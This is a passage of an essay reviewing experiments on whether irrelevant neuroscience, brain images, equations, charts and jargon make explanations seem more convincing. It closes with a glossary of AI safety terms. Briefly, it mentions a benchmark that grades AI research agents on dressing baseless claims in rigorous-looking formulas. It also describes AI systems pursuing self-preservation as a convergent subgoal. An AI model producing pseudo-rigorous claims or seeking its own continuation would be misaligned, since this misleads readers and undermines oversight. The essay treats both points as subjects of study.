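Readers may also have a sensible reason to treat the brain facts as informative. Leong and McKenzie (2020), in *Intentional Use of Logically Irrelevant Neuroscience Information*, suggest that people assume a writer has some reason for including a detail. Someone who reads that the curse of knowledge involves circuits for self-knowledge may infer that self-knowledge is part of the cause, which is close to the good explanation. The experts' ratings are evidence that the brain facts add no explanation on their own, but lay readers could still be using those facts as a hint. If so, their habit is reasonable but misleads them when a writer adds details for show.

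### Pictures of the brain

Weisberg and her colleagues showed their participants no pictures, though many people who cite this research have brain scans in mind. The evidence for an effect of pictures came from *Seeing is believing* (McCabe and Castel, 2008). In the first experiment, 156 students read three invented news articles with bad reasoning. In one of them, researchers found that watching television and doing arithmetic both activate the temporal lobe, and concluded that watching television improves mathematical ability. One article came with a brain image, one with a bar chart and one with no picture. Students agreed more strongly that the reasoning made sense when the article had a brain image.

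In the second experiment, articles with brain images scored higher than articles with coloured maps of brain activity that did not look like a brain. The two-sided *p*-value for this difference is about 0.07, which is weak evidence. In the third, 108 students read a real BBC article about using brain scans to detect lies, and those who saw it with a brain image agreed more strongly that scans could serve as lie detectors. The effect sizes in the three experiments were 0.26, 0.20 and 0.40.

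Michael and colleagues chose the lie-detector article for their replications because it had produced the largest effect. They ran ten experiments with 1,971 people in all. In each, some participants saw the article with the brain image and others without it. In four of the ten, agreement was slightly lower with the image. Combining these results with McCabe and Castel's data, they estimated that the image raised agreement by 0.07 points on a four-point scale (95 percent interval 0.00 to 0.14). The original difference was 0.26 points.

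Cayce Hook and Martha Farah, of the University of Pennsylvania, found something similar. In one of their three experiments, people read about an invented study of obesity and self-control alongside a bar chart, a brain scan or a photograph of cookies. According to the Cognitive Neuroscience Society, the scans made the research more interesting to readers but did not change how they judged its reasoning.

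Farah and Hook also objected to McCabe and Castel's claim that their pictures and charts were "informationally equivalent". The bar chart for the television article showed only the total activation in the temporal lobe, while the brain image showed that the two activities produced activation of similar shape in similar places. The image gave readers slightly more reason to accept the article's argument, which relied on the similarity of the two patterns, so students who rated the article higher may have had a good reason to do so.

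To explain why a sentence about the brain sways readers more than a picture of one, Michael and colleagues considered whether the public had become wary of neuroscience since 2008, but their own replications of the text effect count against that. They thought a likelier reason was that McCabe and Castel's articles were already about brain research, so any effect of neuroscience had happened before the reader looked at the picture. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues' results fit this, since adding a brain image to an explanation that already had a brain sentence did not raise its ratings. These experiments don't show what a brain image would do for an explanation with no neuroscience in it. The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, described a study in which articles about education seemed more credible with both brain facts and a scan, but those articles were also longer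 and had richer pictures.

### How large is the effect overall?

*Neuroscience Explanations Really Do Satisfy (NERDS)* (Bennett and McLaughlin, 2023) combined 60 experiments from 28 publications, with 13,088 participants. The experiments used text or images, and their outcomes ranged from ratings of satisfaction to the verdicts of mock jurors. The average effect was *g* = 0.25 (95 percent interval 0.18 to 0.31), which is small by the usual rule of thumb. Bennett and McLaughlin found signs of publication bias, so the true average is probably smaller.

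The effect also varies widely. Their *prediction interval*, the range that should contain the true effect in 95 percent of new experiments of this kind, runs from −0.22 to 0.72. If the true effects follow a bell curve, about one in seven is zero or negative. The texts participants read and the questions they answered explained more of the variation than their beliefs about mind and brain did.

The effect was larger when the same people saw material both with and without neuroscience, perhaps because the contrast draws attention to the brain facts. The average of 0.25 therefore probably overstates the effect on someone reading a single article.

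Text had a larger effect than images, as one would expect if most of the images accompanied articles that were already about the brain. Effects were also larger when people rated their satisfaction or how well they felt they understood something than when they rated how convincing it was or gave a verdict. Bennett and McLaughlin had not planned this comparison, so it needs more caution than the others. It also overlaps with the comparison between text and images. The experiments modelled on Weisberg's used text and asked about satisfaction, while Michael and colleagues' ten used images and asked about agreement, so images may seem to have a weaker effect partly because of the question people were asked.

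Still, there is good reason to expect brain facts to affect satisfaction more than conviction. Someone who asks why a thing happens wants to hear about a mechanism, and a brain region sounds like part of one. A juror deciding on a verdict, or a reader deciding whether a claim is true, also has other evidence and prior opinions to consider. Rhodes, Rodriguez and Shah (2014), in *Explaining the alluring influence of neuroscience information on scientific reasoning*, gave people flawed studies to evaluate and found that irrelevant neuroscience made them think they understood the mechanism better, but had a smaller effect on their ratings of the article's quality. Bennett and McLaughlin add, in a short summary of the research called *Neuroscience explanations really do satisfy* (2023), that the neuroscience does not change how much people actually understand.

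### Is it the brain, or any more basic science?

The prestige of neuroscience is probably not the only reason irrelevant brain facts make explanations seem better. When Fernandez-Duque and colleagues added irrelevant facts from other "hard" sciences to psychological explanations, these raised ratings less than brain facts did. The effect does not seem to require technical vocabulary either, since ratings were about the same when Weisberg and colleagues replaced terms like "fMRI" and "parietal lobe" with "brain scans" and other plain words. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues suggest that people regard the brain as the engine of the mind, so a fact about the brain sounds like the right kind of answer to a question about behaviour.

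Another possibility is that people like *reductive* explanations, which account for something in terms of its smaller parts or more fundamental processes. If so, irrelevant chemistry should make an explanation in biology seem better, just as irrelevant neuroscience does in psychology. Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor tested this in six sciences with 259 participants in *Examining the Specificity of the Seductive Allure Effect*. The versions of each explanation differed in length by at most four words, and each participant read either only explanations with material from a more basic science or only explanations without it.

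Across all the sciences, the more basic material raised the average rating from 1.04 to 1.26 on a scale from −3 to 3, or about *d* = 0.12. Participants also rated each science for its rigour, its prestige and the gap between its experts and ordinary people. Those ratings make it possible to compare the two accounts:

| Explanation in | Irrelevant material from | Did people rate that science higher? | Effect on the explanation's rating |
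|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | Physics | Yes | Up, not quite significant |
| Biology | Chemistry | Yes | Up, not quite significant |
| Neuroscience | Biology | No | Up, not quite significant |
| Psychology | Neuroscience | Yes | Up, significant |
| Social science | Psychology | Yes | Down |

(For physics, the added material concerned smaller particles or more basic forces, and the rise was again not quite significant.)

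The accounts make different predictions about adding biology to explanations in neuroscience. It should help if people like reduction, because biology is more basic, and hurt if they defer to prestige, because participants rated biology lower than neuroscience. It seemed to help, although the evidence is weak. Neither account predicts that adding psychology would make explanations in social science seem worse. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that it did because people dislike explanations that appeal to individuals.

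One item in this experiment also raises the worry about hints again. Male anole lizards bob their heads to attract females, but they also do it when another male is nearby. The good explanation is that bobbing is a sign of aggression towards rivals. The bad one is only that the lizards are looking for mates and that bobbing is common in the mating season. The researchers added a sentence to both versions linking aggressive behaviour to testosterone. Experts had judged that this sentence explained nothing further, which is true of the good version. But the bad version does not otherwise mention aggression, so the sentence hints at the good explanation, and readers may have had reason to prefer the bad version with it.

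To avoid this problem, Weisberg, Hopkins and Taylor (2018), in *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena*, described findings from five sciences to 82 people without giving any explanations. They asked which methods would help to explain each finding, from analysing atomic structure to analysing statistics about society. When people had to name the single best method, they chose one from the finding's own science 58 percent of the time and one from a more basic science 39 percent of the time. Where the options existed, they picked the science one level more basic on 31 percent of trials, two levels on 6 percent and three levels on 1 percent. When the researchers excluded questions about neuroscience, people chose the science one level more basic more often for psychology than for the other sciences.

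So people don't think the most basic science always explains best. This may be why facts from other hard sciences did little to make the psychological explanations in Fernandez-Duque's study seem better, since most of those sciences are more than one level below psychology. People may have a modest preference for facts from the science one level down, especially for brain facts in explanations of the mind. That fits the results better than a general deference to prestigious science, but the evidence for it outside psychology is still weak.

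### From satisfying explanations to convincing arguments

An explanation tells people why something happens, and an argument tries to persuade them that something is true. Most of the experiments on text are about explanations. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues told participants that all the findings came from solid research and asked them to judge only the explanations. Hopkins and colleagues did the same, in instructions adapted from theirs. Participants in such experiments had no reason to doubt the findings, so a high rating can't mean that brain facts persuaded them the findings were real.

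The lie-detector experiments came closer to testing an argument, since they measured whether people accepted a disputed conclusion, and the brain image made little difference. But the article was full of neuroscience in both conditions, so we can't tell from these experiments how irrelevant brain text would affect belief. Such text might matter most when an argument depends on an explanation. Suppose someone claims that a new teaching method will work because it "engages the brain's reward circuits". The claim still needs evidence that pupils learn more. A reader who feels that they have been given a mechanism may not think to ask for that evidence, much as Trout suggests that people stop looking for alternatives once an explanation feels right. The findings on felt understanding make this plausible, but those studies did not measure it.

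Prior opinions probably limit the effect in political disputes. Scurich and Shniderman (2014), in *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations*, had 150 people read an article about an invented brain-scan study of violent offenders. In one version the study's lead researcher concluded that the death penalty deters crime, and in the other that it does not. Both supporters and opponents of the death penalty thought better of the neuroscience when the conclusion favoured their side. A second experiment, about abortion and whether a fetus feels pain, had the same pattern. But neither experiment included a version without neuroscience, so the scans could still have made the articles somewhat more persuasive to both sides.

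## Do equations and charts lend credibility they have not earned?

Equations may impress readers in much the same way as brain facts, but most readers are less able to check them. Readers can see that naming the frontal lobe does not explain the curse of knowledge, even if they know nothing about the frontal lobe. But if they can't read an equation, they have to trust that it belongs in the argument.

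### A meaningless equation

In *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) tested whether equations lend research credibility it has not earned. A mathematician who had moved into social science, he suspected that his new colleagues were too much in awe of mathematics. Through an online marketplace for small tasks, he recruited 200 American adults with some experience of research, all of whom reported having a postgraduate degree, mostly a master's. Each read the abstracts of two papers published in good journals and rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100. One paper examined whether the Meriam, a people of the Torres Strait in Australia, share their catch as insurance against bad days. The other used matched pairs of job applicants to measure how much a criminal record reduces black and white people's chances of getting work.

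At the end of one abstract, chosen at random, Eriksson added a sentence announcing a mathematical model of "sequential effects", with this equation:

T_PP = T_0 − f·T_0·d_f² − f·T_P·d_f

He had adapted it from a 1984 paper on reaction times. The algebra is valid, and anyone with numbers for T_0, T_P, f and d_f could work out T_PP. But neither abstract defines these symbols, mentions sequential effects or describes anything the symbols could measure, so no value of T_PP would be evidence for or against a finding about shared turtle meat or job offers.

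Eriksson subtracted each person's rating of the unaltered abstract from their rating of the one with the equation. Because chance decided which abstract got the equation, a general preference for one of the papers should cancel out. These are the averages, with intervals worked out from the published standard deviations:

| Field of degree | People | Average advantage of the equation | 95 percent interval |
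|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 | −5.9 to 3.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 | −5.5 to 11.5 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 | 2.0 to 11.2 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 | 5.4 to 22.4 |
| Everyone | 200 | 4.7 | 1.8 to 7.6 |

The overall advantage was small, about 0.22 of the standard deviation of those differences. It varied by field, though Eriksson notes that something other than mathematical training could explain why. He reports no effect among people with medical degrees, but there were only 16 of them, so he could easily have missed an effect as large as the one in the humanities. Experience of reading research did not seem to reduce the effect, which was at least as large among people who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read between 10 and 100.

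One equation and two abstracts are a narrow basis for a claim about mathematics in general. Eriksson concludes that the equation helped both abstracts about equally, but his test can't show this. It compares people who saw the equation in one abstract with people who saw it in the other, and any difference between these groups depends on which abstract people liked better as well as on what the equation added.

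A bigger problem is that the extra sentence, along with its equation, told readers that the researchers had also built a model. Readers who believed this, and assumed that the full paper explained the symbols, had some reason to think better of the research. A control sentence announcing the same model in words alone would have separated the effect of the equation from the effect of the extra work, much as Weisberg and her colleagues used padding to separate the effect of brain facts from that of length. The experiment seems to have no published replication, with or without such a control.

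### Charts and chemical formulas

The best-known evidence on charts is *Blinded with Science* (2014), by Aner Tal and Brian Wansink of Cornell University. Participants read about an invented cold drug, and half also saw a simple bar chart of the trial results already given in the text. *People Are More Swayed by Things That Look Sciencey* (Preston, 2014) reports that 97 percent of those who saw the chart said the drug really reduced illness, compared with 68 percent of those who read only the text. In a second experiment, the chart still raised ratings of the drug even though the group without the chart read the numbers twice. People who agreed more strongly with the statement "I believe in science" were more swayed by the chart.

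In a third experiment, everyone read which elements an anti-inflammatory drug contained, and half also saw its chemical formula, C21H29FO5. Those who saw the formula expected the drug to work for almost six hours on average, and the others for a little under four. The formula only counts atoms, so it gave lay readers no information about how long the drug would last. (The researchers' own wording took the H for helium, when it stands for hydrogen.)

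These experiments had 61, 56 and 57 participants, according to The Journalist's Resource. With about 30 people in each group, a difference has to reach about *d* = 0.5 to be statistically significant, so the true effects may well be smaller than those reported.

Wansink's record is another reason for caution. In September 2018, a Cornell committee found that he had committed academic misconduct, including misreporting data and using problematic statistical techniques, according to KBZK's *Celebrated food researcher to step down after research is questioned* (2018). The following month, The Cornell Daily Sun's *Food science researcher Brian Wansink faces two more retractions* (2018) counted 15 retracted papers by him. Retraction Watch's *The Top 10 Retractions of 2018* reports two more after that and his statement that there had been mistakes but no fraud.

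*Blinded with Science* was not among the retracted papers when Tal defended it in March 2018, in Discover's *Three Years Later, Coauthor of "Blinded with Science" Paper Has Made Some Ironic Retractions*. Tal said he had designed, run and analysed the study himself, and that another researcher had reanalysed one of the datasets and got the same results. If so, the misconduct finding gives little reason to doubt this paper. But a reanalysis can only confirm the calculations, not show that the effect would appear again with new participants.

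In *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?*, Dragicevic and Jansen (2017) repeated the chart experiment four times, with 623 people in all, and found that text with a chart was no more persuasive than text alone, and sometimes less. The chart did seem to help people understand how well the drug worked, but only very slightly. FORRT's *Blinded with science*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists no other attempt. Dragicevic and Jansen's summary mentions only charts, so the result for the chemical formula seems to rest on the original 57 people.

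Even if charts do persuade, readers may have good reason to be persuaded. The New York Times' *A Persuasive Chart Showing How Persuasive Charts Are* quotes the description of the drug trial, which reported "a drop of 40 percent (from 87 to 47 percent)" in colds. The drop was 40 percentage points, or 46 percent of the original rate. A reader confused by the wording could see the right comparison at once from two bars. And if the trial was honest, the drug did reduce illness, so a chart that led more people to say so moved them towards the truth. Political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler likewise found charts better than text at correcting misperceptions, according to the World Economic Forum's *Charts change hearts and minds better than words do* (2018).

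### Mathiness

Mathematics can also mislead when every equation is meaningful but the author connects the equations too loosely to the words. The economist Paul Romer, in *Mathiness in the Theory of Economic Growth* (2015), called this kind of writing *mathiness*. It mixes words and symbols as real mathematical theory does, but a reader can't tell which of the verbal claims the mathematics supports.

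Romer contrasts Robert Solow's use of "capital" in 1956 with Ellen McGrattan and Edward Prescott's use of "location" in 2010. Solow tied the word to a variable in his equations, to figures in national accounts, and to machines and buildings that anyone could see. McGrattan and Prescott added location as an input to their model of production, but they gave it no unit of measurement, and it refers to nothing a person could observe. They also assumed, without explanation, that a country's supply of location is proportional to its population. Romer asks whether an extra 70-year-old retiree adds as much location as an extra five-year-old, and how either would increase output.

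His charge against Robert Lucas and Benjamin Moll is more technical. They described two models of growth as observationally equivalent, which means that no data could tell them apart. In one model, growth settles at a positive rate γ. In the other, economies start with limited knowledge and begin to behave like the first model only when new knowledge arrives, which happens at a very low rate β. A simplified version of the second model shows the problem. Suppose average growth at time *T* is

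growth = γ × (1 − e^(−βT)).

Growth approaches γ, as in the first model, if *T* goes to infinity while β stays fixed, but it approaches zero if β goes to zero while *T* stays fixed. With γ at 2 percent and β at 0.0001 a year, average growth after a century is about 0.02 percent. Economists always observe an economy at some particular date, so they could easily tell the two models apart. Romer says that he and others pointed this out, but Lucas and Moll kept the claim in the published paper.

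Romer fears that mathiness will drive out real theory. Readers can't easily distinguish the two, so after wasting enough time on bad mathematics they stop checking any of it. Authors then have no reason to do it carefully. He suspects this has already happened in growth theory. A 2009 proof by Lucas required a certain ratio to be less than 1, though an equation on the same page implied it was greater than 1. Romer considers this an honest slip, but takes its publication as a sign that colleagues, reviewers and editors weren't reading the mathematics.

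Romer is a party to the dispute. He had long argued for models in which firms have some power over prices, and he took most of his examples from economists who prefer models without it. The economist Noah Smith replied in *Paul Romer on mathiness* (Noahpinion, 2015) that almost all macroeconomic theory is full of mathiness, including most of its best models. Matthew Watson, a political economist at the University of Warwick, objected that Romer treats persistent disagreement as a failure of science, when economists may legitimately differ over how an economy should work. A few chosen papers can show that mathiness exists, but not how common it is or how many readers it convinces.

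Machine learning, the field behind modern AI, has the same incentives. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt applied Romer's term to it. Lipton recalls an experienced colleague telling him early in his doctorate that a paper needed more equations, because even equations that are hard to decipher tend to convince reviewers of technical depth. Software can now supply equations too. *PseudoBench* (2026), which tests how AI research agents contribute to pseudoscience, grades their reports partly on how much their formulas and models make a baseless claim look rigorous.

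### What notation can add

Notation can fix the meaning of a word, as Solow's did for "capital". It can also expose an assumption that would be easy to miss in a sentence. Romer discusses a result that Thomas Piketty and Gabriel Zucman cite: if growth halves and the saving rate stays the same, a country's wealth doubles relative to its income. They write this as

W/Y = s/g,

where W is wealth, Y is income, s is the saving rate and g is the growth rate. If people save 10 percent of income and growth falls from 3 to 1.5 percent, wealth goes from 3.3 to 6.7 times annual income.

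"The saving rate" can mean net or gross saving, however. Piketty and Zucman use net saving, which excludes spending to replace worn-out machines and buildings. With gross saving, which includes it, the formula becomes W/Y = s/(g + δ), where Y is gross income and δ is the share of wealth that wears out each year. If δ is 3 percent and gross saving stays at 18 percent, the same fall in growth raises wealth only from 3 to 4 times gross income. Piketty and Zucman's formula implies that wealth doubles relative to net income, but for that to happen, people would have to raise their gross saving from 18 to 25 percent as growth slowed.

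Romer learned this from a critique by Per Krusell and Anthony Smith. Brad DeLong defended Piketty and Zucman in Equitable Growth's *The Theory of Growth and Inequality* and accused Krusell and Smith of mathiness instead. But the symbols at least make it clear that the two sides need to settle how people's saving changes when growth slows.

Notation also lets other people check the work. Romer could find the slip in Lucas's proof because Lucas had written the proof out. Readers can run Romer's *Appendix* in Mathematica, a mathematics program, to check some of the algebra.

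### Change an input, or delete the formula

A reader who can't follow a derivation can still try a rough test. Change one of the formula's inputs, or delete the formula, and see whether the conclusion moves. If someone turned the minus signs in Eriksson's equation into plus signs, or crossed the whole thing out, the findings about food sharing and criminal records would stay exactly as they were. The equation therefore gives them no support. (They may still be true, since both papers had other evidence.)

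Romer's own paper contains a formula that passes. He wants to know what determines how much people gain from an invention like the mobile phone. In a simple case, the total gain is

S = (2m − 1)/m² × N,

where N is the number of people in the market and m is the price divided by the cost of producing one more unit. If a monopolist doubles the price, m goes from 1 to 2 and the gain falls to 75 percent of what it was. If the market grows from a village of 100 people to a world of 10 billion, the gain rises by a factor of 100 million. In this example, then, the size of the market matters far more than the monopolist's price. But change the input so that the market grows by only a tenth, and the price matters more. Without the formula, a reader would know that both things matter but would have no way to compare them.

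A formula can pass this test and still be worthless, because its inputs may be arbitrary. In 2005 Barbara Fredrickson and Marcial Losada claimed that people flourish when their positive emotions outnumber their negative ones by at least about 2.9 to 1. They got this figure from equations that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz had used to model convection in fluids. One constant in the calculation was 8/3. If the other constants stay the same, changing it to 2 lowers the threshold to about 2.2, and changing it to 3 raises the threshold to about 3.2. The conclusion depends on the constant, but a value that suits a model of moving fluid need not suit human emotions. *The complex dynamics of wishful thinking* (2013), a critique of this work, argues that anyone who applies such equations to people must justify them with theory, evidence or both. When changing an input changes the conclusion, as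 it may in a forecast like the one behind the AI scenario "AI 2027", the reader still needs to find out where the author got the number.

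## Does technical jargon help or hurt with lay readers?

Most readers can't tell whether a technical term belongs in an argument, just as they can't tell whether an equation does. But they can skip an equation, whereas a technical term is part of the sentence. *Jargon* (specialist vocabulary that outsiders to a field don't know) could put readers off by making a text harder to read, or win them over by suggesting expertise, and experimenters have reported both results.

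### Jargon as an obstacle

Bullock, Colón Amill and colleagues (2019), in *Jargon as a barrier to effective science communication*, had 650 American adults read three paragraphs, one each on self-driving cars, surgical robots and the 3D printing of living tissue. Some people read versions with ten technical terms per paragraph, and others read versions with plain words in their place. In an example from Ohio State University's *The use of jargon kills people’s interest in science, politics* (2020), the technical version said that a surgical robot works "because of AI integration through motion scaling and tremor reduction", and the plain version said that its programming makes its movements more precise and less shaky.

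People who read the jargon rated the paragraphs 4.57 out of 7 for ease, against 5.27 for the plain versions, or about *d* = 0.7. Half of them could see a definition by moving the mouse over a term, but this made no detectable difference. (They had to go looking for the definitions, and some may not have bothered.)

The effect on people's opinions of the technologies was much smaller. Bullock and colleagues estimated it as an *indirect effect*, by multiplying the steps in a supposed chain of causes. Removing the jargon raised ease by 0.73 points. Each extra point of ease went with 0.30 points less resistance to the message, and each point of resistance went with 0.51 points more perceived risk:

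0.73 × (−0.30) × 0.51 = −0.11.

So plain wording lowered perceived risk by about a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale and, by the same method, raised support for the technologies by 0.08 points. Bullock and colleagues call these effects large because their model accounts for about a fifth of the variation in people's answers. But that figure covers everything in the model, including the tendency of people who resist a message to dislike its subject. Only the wording was randomly assigned, so cause and effect may also be reversed in the later steps. For example, someone who already distrusts self-driving cars may find a paragraph about them tiresome to read.

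In 2020, Hillary Shulman and the same team reported in *The Effects of Jargon on Processing Fluency, Self-Perceptions, and Scientific Engagement* that jargon also lowered people's interest in science and their sense of understanding it. The participants were the same 650 people, so this is not an independent test.

Shulman and Bullock (2020), in *Don't dumb it down*, ran an experiment with 393 people in the first weeks of the COVID-19 lockdowns. Jargon made a text about flood risk harder to read by 0.47 points and one about federal emergency policy harder by 0.74, but it did not make a text about COVID-19 harder to read. Shulman and Bullock suggest that people will put up with difficult words when a subject is urgent. Alternatively, people may have already learned the COVID-19 words from the news.

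They also conclude that jargon made the two less urgent texts less persuasive, but this is true only of its effect through difficulty. Their model has a direct effect as well. Among people who found a text equally easy, those who read jargon rated the message 0.35 points *more* credible. For emergency policy, the overall change in credibility is therefore about

−0.22 (through difficulty) + 0.35 (directly) = +0.13.

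The same sum for resistance also gives +0.12, so jargon may have made readers slightly more inclined to argue with a message even though they found it slightly more credible. These totals are rough because the model assumes the same direct effect for all three topics, but they suggest that jargon can put readers off and impress them at the same time. The 2019 results for risk and support also include only the effect through difficulty, so a direct effect may offset them in a similar way.

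Being hard to follow doesn't always make a speaker less credible. In *Effects of Jargon and Source Accent on Receptivity to Science Communication*, Americans listened to a speaker with either a standard American or a Hispanic accent. Jargon made both speakers harder to follow, but only the one with the Hispanic accent lost credibility by using it.

### Jargon as a patch

In *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, Cruz and Lombrozo (2025) ran nine preregistered experiments on 6,698 people to explain the conflicting results. They noticed that the studies that found that jargon helped had mostly added it to poor explanations and asked how satisfying the result was, while those that found harm had mostly replaced plain words with jargon in fuller explanations and asked how comprehensible the result was.

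Their first three experiments varied all of these. One of the topics was why some candy gives off light when someone crushes it. In paraphrase, the circular explanations were these:

| Version | Explanation |
|---|---|
| Plain | Because someone crushes the candy, visible light can result. |
| Jargon added | Because someone crushes the candy and charged leptons collide, it can give off visible light in the form of electromagnetic waves. |
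| Jargon substituted | Because charged leptons collide, visible electromagnetic waves can come out. |

Charged leptons are a family of particles that includes the electron, and visible electromagnetic waves are light. The complete explanation was that crushing hard sugar produces static electricity, which discharges energy, and the candy absorbs this energy and emits it as light. A third set of explanations gave only part of the mechanism.

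Each participant read explanations of three topics, each in a different version, and rated them from 1 to 7. The table shows the average rating for the plain text and how much the jargon changed it. An asterisk marks changes that did not differ significantly from zero.

| | Circular (Study 1A) | Partial (Study 1B) | Complete (Study 1C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Satisfaction**, plain text | 2.81 | 3.91 | 4.40 |
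| Jargon added | +0.68 | −0.02* | −0.08* |
| Jargon substituted | +0.40 | −0.31 | −0.39 |
| **Comprehensibility**, plain text | 4.25 | 4.82 | 5.23 |
| Jargon added | −0.10* | −0.60 | −0.55 |
| Jargon substituted | −0.48 | −0.94 | −0.83 |

Jargon made explanations more satisfying only when they were circular. The largest gain was 0.68 points, or roughly *d* = 0.4. Even with that gain, the circular explanations were less satisfying than the jargon-free partial ones in the next experiment. Jargon never made an explanation easier to understand, and usually made it harder.

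This accounts for much of the conflict. Bullock and colleagues replaced plain words with jargon in paragraphs that described how a technology works, and in fuller explanations like these, that change lowers both ratings. In the experiments on irrelevant neuroscience, the clearest gains came from adding technical material to circular explanations. Shulman, whose own studies had found harm, co-wrote a commentary in Nature that credits the new work with fresh insights (Rogers and Shulman, 2025, *Scientific jargon can be ‘satisfying’ — but misleading*). But the results on support and perceived risk still need their own explanation, because readers can be satisfied with an explanation of a technology without supporting the technology.

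Cruz and Lombrozo propose that readers find circular explanations more satisfying with jargon, even though they understand them no better, because they assume the jargon fills a gap they would notice in a plain version. In Study 2A, 1,014 people rated how satisfying an explanation was and how many gaps it had. Adding jargon to circular explanations made them seem to have fewer gaps and raised satisfaction by 0.80 points. It had almost no effect on satisfaction with complete explanations (−0.04). In a *mediation analysis*, which splits an effect into the part that runs through another variable and the part that doesn't, perceived gaps accounted for 0.48 points of the gain, and 0.37 remained unexplained.

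Jargon also made the source seem more expert, but it did so even for complete explanations, which it did not make more satisfying. Perceived expertise therefore can't fully explain why jargon made circular explanations more satisfying. It may explain part of the effect, because jargon raised perceived expertise somewhat more for circular explanations.

Perhaps the jargon really did fill the gap. The plain explanation of the candy gives no cause beyond the crushing, but "charged leptons collide" at least hints at one. To rule this out, Cruz and Lombrozo replaced the technical terms with invented words. In Study 2B, which had 509 participants, food waste in landfills underwent "dryholysis and egenacidosis" instead of hydrolysis and acidogenesis. In Study 2C, 1,012 people read the explanations as social media posts, with invented words that gave even fewer clues. Invented jargon still made explanations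 more satisfying, and perceived gaps accounted for the whole effect:

| Study | Kind of jargon | Gain through perceived gaps | Remaining gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2A | Real | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| 2B | Invented | 0.32 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| 2C | Invented, with fewer clues | 0.29 | 0.00 |

Meaningless words can therefore make an explanation more satisfying. But the total gain fell from 0.85 to 0.42 to 0.29 as the words conveyed less information. The experiments also differed in other ways, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that readers of real jargon were partly responding to information in it.

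Study 2C is also the closest of these experiments to ordinary reading, because it compared responses between participants. But they all first read two other posts, one of each kind, to make them more sensitive to the difference, so someone who comes across a single post might react less.

The mediation analysis has the same weakness as Bullock's. People rated gaps and satisfaction one after the other on the same page, and liking an explanation may lead someone to report fewer gaps in it. Cruz and Lombrozo's later experiments, which prompted people to notice the gaps, support their account more strongly.

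Hopkins and colleagues found that people rated explanations more highly when they included irrelevant material from a more basic science. Three preregistered experiments in *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?* (2025) failed to reproduce this effect, so we can't assume that any technical padding will raise ratings.

Treating jargon as a sign of knowledge can still be reasonable, as it was for Goldman's novice. The inference failed in Studies 2B and 2C because the researchers had made up the words. It will also fail when a writer uses a real term to gloss over a step that nobody has worked out.

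### Overconfidence after jargon and after plain text

Jargon can also make readers overrate what they have learned. Cruz and Lombrozo had people read circular explanations, with and without jargon, predict how good an explanation they could write, and then write one. In Study 4, 421 other people rated the explanations of the 374 writers who had made a proper attempt.

Writers who had read jargon left it out of their own explanations 78 percent of the time. In those cases, reading jargon had raised their predictions by 0.79 points, but other people rated their explanations only 0.14 points higher than those of writers who had read plain text, which was not a significant difference. When writers reused the jargon, their explanations scored 0.92 points higher. The jargon may have also impressed the new readers, or people who remember technical terms may write better explanations anyway.

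Cruz and Lombrozo had predicted that people who read jargon would overestimate their explanations, but on the whole the writers underestimated them. In an unplanned analysis, they then checked whether the writers who expected higher ratings got them. The correlation between predictions and ratings was 0.06 for writers who dropped the jargon, 0.16 for those who kept it, and 0.15 for those who had read plain text. Cruz and Lombrozo conclude that the writers who dropped the jargon were uniquely bad at judging their own ability. That goes too far, since all three correlations are weak and do not differ significantly by the usual test.

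Other researchers worry that plain text makes people overconfident. After reading a popular article, people may feel they can judge a scientific claim for themselves when they still need an expert. Researchers call this the *easiness effect* and credit it to experiments by Scharrer and colleagues from 2012 onwards. Cruz and Lombrozo found something like it in their first three experiments, where people who had read jargon were more inclined to consult an expert before deciding whether the explanation was true. In an earlier summary of those experiments, *The effect of jargon on perceptions of explanation quality* (2024), they counted this among the harms of jargon, but in their 2025 paper they call it arguably a benefit.

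Fick, Rudolph and Hendriks (2025), in *Jargon avoidance in the public communication of science*, looked for the easiness effect in 1,192 people and did not find it. Participants read a text with more or less jargon, then reported whether they agreed with it, how certain they were and whether they wanted to ask an expert. Avoiding jargon did not make participants overconfident. It made the author seem more honest and better-intentioned, and no less expert.

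This was not an exact repeat of the earlier studies, so the easiness effect may depend on the text. Popular articles often leave out caveats as well as technical terms, and the missing caveats could easily make a reader overconfident. Greater confidence after reading plain text may also be justified if people understood more. To show overconfidence, researchers would have to compare how sure readers are with how often they are right.

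### The vocabulary of AI safety

People who work on AI safety have a large vocabulary of their own, much of it from online forums. These are five of its terms:

| Term | Plain meaning | What the term adds |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental convergence | Systems with very different goals tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. | It makes the claim general, so an AI need not value survival for its own sake. |
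| Scalable oversight | Ways for people to check and control AI systems that are more capable than they are. | It separates this problem from that of checking work people could do themselves. |
| Mesa-optimizer | A trained system that itself looks for ways to reach some goal. | It separates the goal that training rewards from the goal the system ends up with. |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | What humanity would want if it were wiser, better informed and had longer to reflect. | It separates this from what people now say they want. |
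| P(doom) | The probability someone gives to an AI-caused catastrophe such as human extinction. | Very little. People who quote a figure may have different catastrophes and dates in mind. |

The distinctions can be worth having, but a writer can explain them without the terms. *AI safety lingo* explains the third with the example of a chef who wants to make a good risotto, learns that seasoning matters a lot, and develops a process for perfecting it. That process has its own aim, perfect seasoning, which the chef could come to care about more than the risotto.

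Even specialists in AI often don't know AI safety terms. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with training or work experience in machine learning. 63 percent had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, and 77 percent were equally unfamiliar with coherent extrapolated volition. People who knew the terms tended to worry more, and Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read that research, and Field recruited some participants through an AI safety fellowship. 51 percent agreed that advanced AI systems will develop drives towards self-preservation and control, so some people must have accepted much of the idea of instrumental convergence without knowing what the term meant.

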